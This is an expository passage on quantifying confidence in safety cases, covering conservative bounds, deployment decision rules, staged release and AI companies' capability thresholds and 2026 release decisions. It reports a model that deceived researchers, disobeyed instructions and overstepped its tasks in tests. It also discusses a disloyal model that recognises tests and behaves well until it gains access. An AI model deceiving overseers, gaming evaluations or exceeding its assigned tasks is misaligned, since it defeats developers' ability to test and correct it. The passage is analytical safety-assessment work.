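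An engineer could avoid this by calculating the spread of the product and adding a margin only once, at the end. But that calculation must account for any dependence between the factors. If it wrongly assumes independence, the margin will be too small.

| Correlation between the factors' logarithms | Percentile reached by multiplying three 95th percentiles | Percentile reached by a 95% limit that assumes independence |
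| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.8th | 95th |
| 0.5 | 97.8th | 88th |
| 1 | 95th | 83rd |

If the errors are perfectly correlated, they don't cancel, and multiplying the percentiles gives exactly the intended caution. The limit that assumes independence then has a 17% chance of being too low.

However, multiplying cautious values does not always give a cautious product. Suppose each of three independent factors has a 96% chance of being 1 and a 4% chance of being 100. The 95th percentile of each is 1, so an engineer who multiplies the three percentiles gets 1. The chance that at least one factor is 100 is 1 − 0.96³, or 11.5%, more than double the intended 5%. Without knowing the shape of the distributions or their dependence, the engineer can claim only 85% confidence in the product of three 95% limits, by the Fréchet bound.

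### Counterexamples to numerical confidence

Some critics doubt that anyone should calculate confidence in a whole safety argument. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve methods for NASA. Where they could, they reproduced each method's example and then altered it to see whether the answer was still plausible. They found implausible answers for nine methods. They couldn't test the other three this way because they had no worked example for two, and the third's example wasn't suitable.

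With one method, good evidence about some hazards masked bad evidence about another. Graydon and Holloway applied it to an argument covering 21 hazards and cut the rating of the evidence on one of them from 0.8 to 0.05. The overall safety rating fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, and the argument still counted as acceptable. When they then merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, the overall rating dropped to 0.079 and the argument no longer counted as acceptable.

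With another method, reducing confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. A third method, which relied on a checklist about staff, could give very high confidence in a list of hazards compiled by two engineers known to be incompetent, provided that they worked independently and someone had documented their training.

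Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these results because the assessor checks the logic first. An assessor who found almost no support for the claim about one hazard would reject that claim, and the assessment would stop before anyone calculated a number. They also multiply the confidence in safety by the confidence that the list of hazards is complete. If the confidence in safety is 90% given a complete list, it falls to 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and to 0.09% when confidence in the list is 0.1%.

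One objection to averaging confidences is that merging or splitting hazards changes the result. If two claims have confidences of 95% and 50%, the simple average is 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten claims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. The paper treats this objection as contrived because hazards usually divide naturally, and each smaller claim would have less evidence and so lower confidence. Weighting by risk answers the objection more directly. If the two original claims each carry half the risk, and the ten smaller claims share the first one's half, the weighted average stays at 72.5%.

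The reply works for the extreme cases but is weaker for moderate ones. Suppose an assessor has 95% confidence in the claim about each of 20 hazards and 70% in the claim about a 21st, with all 21 weighted equally. The assessor might accept all the claims as true, and the average confidence would be 93.8%. Bloomfield and Rushby say that calculating confidence helps to reveal such weak claims, but a regulator would need to see the separate figures, not only the average, to notice this one.

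The reply also does not meet Graydon and Holloway's main demand, which is for evidence that the numbers are accurate when ordinary safety analysts produce them. Graydon and Holloway found little such evidence. In one experiment, 31 students rated arguments on a five-point scale, and their ratings typically differed from the method's by about one point. The students' ratings changed by about as much when they repeated the exercise. The researchers had also used the same data to calibrate the method. Bloomfield and Rushby support their method with derivations and worked examples, not with trials of this kind.

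A more defensible use of these calculations is to find the steps where more evidence would help most. In the cyber-misuse example, raising confidence in detection from 48% to 80% would lift the product from 22% to 36%, while raising confidence in the update from 81% to 100% would lift it only to 27%. The developer should therefore work on detection first, and this conclusion would hold even if the invented figures were fairly far off.

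Using the final number to approve a system requires stronger evidence. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different analysts reach similar figures for the same argument, and whether different but equally acceptable arguments for the same system yield similar figures. They also propose comparing past figures with accident records, though accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential.

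## Deciding on a bound: approve, restrict, extend in stages or refuse

A deployer or regulator usually has to decide on a system long before accident records can confirm its predicted risk. A simple way to use a bound in that decision is to compare the benefit of one use with the harm it might do. Let B be the benefit of one use, L the loss if that use causes harm, and b an upper bound on the probability of harm, already discounted for doubt about its assumptions. The expected loss is at most b × L, so

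if B > b × L, the use does more good than harm on average.

If B is smaller than b × L, nothing follows about the true balance, because the true probability may be far below b.

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to pay its invoices. The agent saves £3 per invoice, and a wrong payment costs £2,000, so the break-even probability is 3/2,000, or 0.0015. With a discounted bound of 0.001, the expected loss per invoice is at most £2, and the company gains at least £1 per invoice on average. With a discounted bound of 0.01, the expected loss could be as high as £20. But if the true probability is 0.0001, the expected loss is only 20p, and the company gives up an average of £2.80 per invoice by refusing the agent.

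Allowing for doubt about a bound can change the decision. An assessor who is 99% sure that the probability of a £2,000 loss is below 0.0005 might multiply 0.0005 by £2,000, get an expected loss of £1, and approve. The worst-case calculation assumes that the loss is certain if the bound is wrong. The probability is then x + y − xy, where x is the 1% doubt and y is the bound. This comes to 0.0105, so the expected loss could be £21.

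The benefit and the loss are uncertain too, so a cautious assessor uses a low estimate for B and a high one for L. The rule also ignores who gains, who loses, and whether the losses come one at a time or all at once. A single fault that misdirects 10,000 payments in one night could bankrupt the company even if the agent is worth having on average. Such a company needs a separate limit on its largest possible loss.

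### Choices when the bound is too high

An assessor who can't approve the agent at 0.0105 still has several choices, and each of the first four in the table brings the expected loss below the £3 benefit.

| Choice | Example | Highest expected loss per invoice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gather evidence | The agent pays ten representative invoices correctly | £1.70 |
| Tighten the analysis | Engineers show that the agent would get at most 5% of payments wrong even if the main argument fails | £1.99 |
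| Cut exposure | The agent may pay only invoices of up to £200 | £2.10 |
| Add a safeguard | A clerk checks every payment for £1 and catches at least 95% of the wrong ones | £2.05, including the clerk |
| Refuse | Staff go on paying the invoices | None from the agent, but the £3 saving is lost |

The first figure comes from a worst-case calculation by Bishop and colleagues, in which ten failure-free demands lower the bound from 0.0105 to 0.00085. Ten invoices are enough only because the assessor already had strong evidence, and they help only if someone would notice a wrong payment.

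A trial can be worthwhile even when the rule doesn't yet support general use. Ten trial invoices carry an expected loss of at most £210 and save £30, so the trial costs at most £180 on average. If all ten are right, the company gains at least £1.30 on each later invoice and recovers the cost of the trial after about 140 of them. It could make the trial cheaper by having a clerk hold each payment until someone has checked it.

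The best choice depends on the source of the doubt. If the assessor suspects that the test invoices are easier than real ones, more test invoices won't help, but a £200 limit will.

### Who has to prove what

In a safety case regime, whoever wants to use the system has the burden of showing that it is safe enough. The new UN rules for automated vehicles also put this burden on the manufacturer. Who has the burden matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. In the earlier example, a test of 1,000 uses with up to three harms can't show whether a system meets a criterion of 0.001. The system would then have to stay off the market if the manufacturer had the burden of proof, but the regulator would have to allow it if the burden were the regulator's.

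There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. It has the data, can pay for more tests, and profits if the system is approved. If someone else had to prove the system dangerous, the manufacturer could also gain by testing less, since a short test rarely proves danger.

A regulator can err by approving a bad system or by refusing a good one. Let q be the regulator's degree of belief that the system is good, A the cost of wrongly approving a bad one, and R the cost of wrongly refusing a good one. Approval has the lower expected cost if (1 − q) × A is less than q × R, which means

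q > A / (A + R).

If a wrong approval is 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the regulator needs to be at least 95% sure that approval is right before granting it. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold rises to 99.9%. A fixed convention such as 95% therefore assumes a particular ratio between the two harms, which may be wrong for the system in question.

Wrong refusals are easy to overlook because nobody can name the people whom the refused system would have saved. Wrong approvals do less harm if someone can detect the problem and withdraw the system quickly, but withdrawal doesn't always undo the harm. In their trial with a fictional robot maker, Barrett and colleagues considered a plan to take an AI coding agent offline if it proved unsafe. One difficulty was that the agent's code might already be in robots that customers had bought.

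### Sizewell B

At Sizewell B, the British reactor in the earlier examples, experts could not agree that the software met the original limit of 0.0001, so engineers relaxed the limit to 0.001. Bishop and colleagues explain that either the software or a simpler hardware system could shut the reactor down, and that a stronger claim for the hardware helped to make the relaxed limit acceptable for the software.

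In a hypothetical case, the claimed probability of failure per demand is 0.0001 for the software and 0.001 for the hardware. If the two systems fail independently, both fail on one demand in 10 million. Swapping the two claims gives the same result, so a stronger claim for the hardware can offset a weaker one for the software.

But the hardware system at Sizewell B performed fewer functions than the software. Suppose it covered only 99% of demands, and the other 1% depended on the software alone. Swapping the claims would then raise the overall failure probability from about 1.1 to about 10 in a million. An engineer who weakens one claim and strengthens another therefore has to check every kind of demand, and whether the two systems could fail together.

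The regulators licensed the reactor on qualitative evidence. The software went through extensive statistical testing only later, and the results supported a bound of 0.001 at a high confidence level. That good outcome doesn't prove that the evidence was sufficient when the regulators decided, because a decision based on weak evidence can also turn out well.

Bishop and colleagues point out that in this case it was unclear how confident the assessor was in 0.001, how confident the regulator needed to be, or how far confidence in 0.0001 had fallen short. Without those figures, nobody could discount the bound or weigh approving against waiting.

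The case was also easier to test than many others, because a few thousand simulated demands can test a claim that the probability of failure per demand is 0.001. Civil aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and supporting it at 95% confidence would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years for one system. Some railway signalling has a limit a thousand times stricter.

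### As confident as reasonably practicable

After Sizewell B was licensed, a British advisory committee on nuclear safety set up a study group on computer systems, chaired by one of Bishop's co-authors. The group's 1998 report recommended that official guidance clarify how much confidence an adequate safety case needs. During the group's discussions, someone proposed that developers should have to make the assessment "as confident as reasonably practicable" (ACARP), in addition to keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable. Nobody had adopted this principle when Bishop and colleagues wrote in 2011.

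Under such a principle, a developer would keep gathering evidence until further evidence would cost far more than it was worth. For a bound of 0.001, the zero-failure formula gives a natural stopping point.

| Confidence | Clean demands | Extra demands | Doubt removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 4,603 | – | – |
| 99.9% | 6,905 | 2,302 | 0.9 percentage points |
| 99.99% | 9,206 | 2,301 | 0.09 percentage points |

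Each step costs about the same as the one before but removes a tenth as much doubt. Well before reaching 99.99%, the developer would usually do better to spend the money checking the oracle or the mix of test demands, because doubt about those would be much larger than 0.1%.

ACARP alone would let a developer who finds evidence very expensive stop at low confidence and still claim to have done everything practicable. The rule for risk avoids this because, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, some risks are intolerable whatever it would cost to reduce them. ACARP would need a similar minimum, a level of confidence below which the decision is to refuse.

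British nuclear guidance now requires a team independent of the supplier to check the finished software, the production process and the test programme. If the checks find a weakness in production, the developer must compensate with measures aimed at that weakness. This builds confidence, but the guidance quoted by Bishop and colleagues does not specify how much.

### Safe operation as evidence for more operation

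For many systems, no practical test before release can support the bound that society wants. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose claiming only that a system will probably get through a limited further period without a mishap. If it does, the clean record supports the same claim about a longer period.

The assessor starts with a degree of belief P that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. The system then completes some amount of operation cleanly, and the assessor considers a further amount k times as large. Let s be the chance that a faulty system would have got through the operation so far. The chance of a mishap in the further period is

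(1 − P) × s × (1 − s^k) / (P + (1 − P) × s).

Nobody knows s, so the assessor uses the value that makes a mishap most likely, as in the earlier worst-case calculation for clean demands. For P = 67% and k = 1, that value is about 0.45, which gives a 10% chance of a mishap.

The table gives the initial belief an assessor needs for different amounts of further operation.

| Further operation, as a multiple of clean operation so far | For a 90% chance of no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
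| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

Safe operation adds a lot to an assessor's confidence when the next step is small. An assessor with only 50% initial belief can be 95% confident about a further period one fifth as long as the last. In the bottom row, the assessor's confidence comes almost entirely from the initial belief.

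### A schedule for test cars

In the worked example, a developer tests automated cars that each drive 10,000 km a month. The assessor is 80% sure that the cars cause at most one accident per 100 million km, and wants a 90% chance of no accident in each new stage. Under the table above, the cars can then drive a further distance of up to three times what they have already driven.

| Stage | Cars | Clean driving so far, in car-months | Further driving allowed | Driving in this stage |
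| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Month 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 1 |
| Month 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Month 3 | 9 | 4 | 12 | 9 |
| Next 4.3 months | 9 | 13 | 39 | 39 |

The cars have faults, but these make a negligible difference over such a short test. At the assumed accident rate, even 100 car-months would carry only a 1% chance of an accident.

Month 1 has no earlier driving to support it, so the 10% limit doesn't apply there. With 80% belief that the cars are practically safe, the chance of an accident in that month could be close to 20% in the worst case. That is also roughly the limit for the whole schedule, because accidents are likely only if the 80% belief is wrong. The stages reduce the number of cars on the road when a bad design first fails, though they don't make the design safer. If a bad design causes one accident per car-month on average, starting with 1,000 cars would lead to about 1,000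 accidents in the first month, compared with about one when starting with a single car.

The allowance is an amount of driving, so a growing fleet uses it up faster. If five vehicles have run for two years in a mine or factory, and the assessor's belief allows five times as much further operation, those five could run for another ten years. If ten new vehicles instead join the fleet every month, the allowance lasts about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the allowance from falling below about 15 months.

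For an AI service, the allowance can run out within hours. After a million clean conversations, an assessor with the same 80% belief could support three million more. If the full release draws ten million conversations a day, those would last about seven hours. A developer would have to limit access for the stages to have any effect, and detect harm before the allowance runs out.

### Assumptions and objections

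Like the zero-failure bound, the calculation assumes an unchanged system, independent mishaps and a record that represents later use. Summer driving is poor evidence about winter, and one test car can't sample all the regions where a fleet will drive. Frequent software updates break the assumption of an unchanged system unless the developer can show that each new version is at least as safe as the old one.

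The initial belief in a fault-free system is plausible for a simple safety monitor in a controlled setting, such as a device that brakes for fixed obstacles. For a car on public roads or a large neural network, the assessor can at most believe that the failure rate is very low. The calculation then works for a short initial period, but even a good system will eventually have a mishap, after which this method gives no confidence in future operation. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini leave the question of how to continue to later work.

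A more basic objection is that staged use tests the system on the public. Pedestrians near the nine cars did not agree to an accident risk of up to 10%, and most of the benefit goes to other people. The best reply is that every new system has a first day of real use, and starting small exposes fewer people than starting large. But that doesn't justify skipping safer tests or letting the developer choose the 10%.

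Developers can partly answer the objection by counting near misses or breaches of a safety margin as mishaps, so that a stage ends before anyone gets hurt. This works only if these warnings come before the harm. Stages offer little protection against a failure whose first occurrence is a catastrophe, or against an AI model that behaves well until it has more access.

### Capability thresholds in place of probabilities

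AI companies usually decide by asking whether a model has reached a certain level of ability, and rarely by comparing a probability of harm with a limit. In an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic paired each capability threshold with required safeguards meant to reduce risk to acceptable levels. For example, a model that could give serious help with chemical or biological weapons would need stronger protection against misuse and theft.

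A threshold is easier to test than a probability of catastrophe, but someone still has to show that a model below it is safe enough without the safeguards and that a model above it is safe enough with them. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some companies stop development or withhold a model when it crosses a threshold, while others use thresholds to decide which safeguards to add. Companies also tend to judge each risk separately, with no stated way of deciding whether the combined risk is acceptable.

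Stelling and colleagues argue that a framework should commit the company to pausing if it can't put the required safeguards in place. Most of the twelve frameworks they studied use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for such steps, and often leave unclear who makes the final decision. Outsiders therefore can't predict what the company will do when a model crosses a threshold.

Anthropic's newer policy relies more on published reasoning. Anthropic now issues risk reports that explain whether it thinks its models' risks are justified, and safety roadmaps whose goals are "not hard commitments". In an earlier 2026 copy of the policy, Anthropic listed some measures and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

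GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the reports cover both overall risk and marginal risk, the risk that Anthropic's own models add. Anthropic can therefore report that the industry's risk is unacceptably high and still proceed. If it relies partly on marginal risk, it needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors.

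Marginal risk, the risk a company itself adds, is the right measure for some decisions, since one company can't remove the risk that others create. But if six companies each add half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster, each can call its own share small while the total is about 3%. Only a body with authority over all six can apply a limit to the total.

### Two decisions in autumn 2026

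One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of AI improvement. In early November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, reports that Anthropic had not yet found that any current model met the threshold, and that it was considering policy changes to preserve human control.

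Three days later, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already urged the industry in September to slow down.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It said it relied on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). One day earlier, the company's report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's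 research.

The 2024 wording in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* already allowed decisions based on forecasts, because it covered progress that the company "observed or projected". The threshold at that time was two years' worth of average progress in one year, or roughly a thousandfold increase in effective training compute instead of the usual 35-fold.

Acting on a forecast makes sense when safeguards take time to build. If Anthropic's forecast is too high, the company prepares too early and loses some money and speed. If it waits for proof, the models may be in use before the safeguards are ready. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast that the company makes for itself, and the company can change it. The forecast's value depends on what Anthropic does differently because of it.

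OpenAI made a simpler decision in September, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

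OpenAI did not need an upper bound on harm to refuse, because catching a model deceiving people in tests is direct evidence of the problem. Tests that found no deception would have been much weaker grounds for approval. The news reports give no numerical limit, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether a slightly better one would pass.

Refusing to release a model doesn't settle whether the company's own staff may use it. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that little is known about how they make decisions about internal use.

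### Outside auditors

Companies that judge their own models have a financial interest in the result, and few have strong internal checks. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied scored zero on internal audit. California's law requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violations, but Stelling and colleagues find it unclear what would count as one.

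An Illinois law signed in July is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). At the federal level, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The agreement carries out the voluntary White House accord of September 2026.

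An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it described, counted every attempt and applied the safeguards it promised. But if the framework sets no measurable limit, the auditor can confirm that the company followed it without learning whether the risk is tolerable. Auditors also need access to the evidence and permission to report what they find. METR had access, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published version.

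Barrett and colleagues suggest requiring the person who approves a system to show that they can explain the safety argument, predict what would follow if part of it failed, and revise it when new evidence arrives. They have designed tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

### Acting without high assurance

Developers of very capable AI may be unable to support a low bound on catastrophic harm. Suppose an assessor puts a 10% probability on a model secretly working against its developers, and the model then passes tests that a loyal model is five times as likely to pass as a disloyal one. The probability falls to about 2%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take further evidence that is about 22 times as likely from a loyal model as from a disloyal one. More tests of the same kind won't provide that if a disloyal model can recognise them and behave well. The developer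 could instead show that its safeguards would contain a disloyal model, but would then need high confidence in them.

A rule of "no bound, no deployment" could keep a company from deploying for years. Some people argue that a careful company shouldn't stop alone, because less careful competitors would take the lead. They say it should deploy on weaker evidence and use its position to reduce the danger from others. The argument has some force for a company that really is more careful. But every company can believe it is more careful than the others, and the argument gives a regulator no reason to let all of them proceed.

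Civil aviation is a partial precedent for approval on weaker evidence. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini explain that Western regulators accept evidence that the developer followed demanding engineering practices, rather than requiring statistical proof that design faults in aircraft software meet the one-in-a-billion limit. But aviation has decades of mandatory incident reports, and accident rates have fallen steadily in that time. Frontier AI changes much faster and has no comparable record.

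Researchers also disagree about whether safety cases are the right tool for such decisions. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. Greenblatt thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins, Habli and Morgan reply in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that building a proper safety case includes collecting evidence, from the start of development until the system's retirement. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe to use because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and the final tests are only part of the argument. They think much work on AI safety cases begins too late, when the model already exists and the only question is whether to release it.

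Starting earlier would give developers more choices, such as changing the training data to limit knowledge of weapons, but it wouldn't produce a low bound where none is available. Weaker evidence can still support a restricted use whose worst outcome is tolerable and reversible, because the discounted bound is then multiplied by a small loss. The same evidence supports much less when one failure could kill thousands of people, and a regulator who approves anyway accepts a risk that nobody has bounded.
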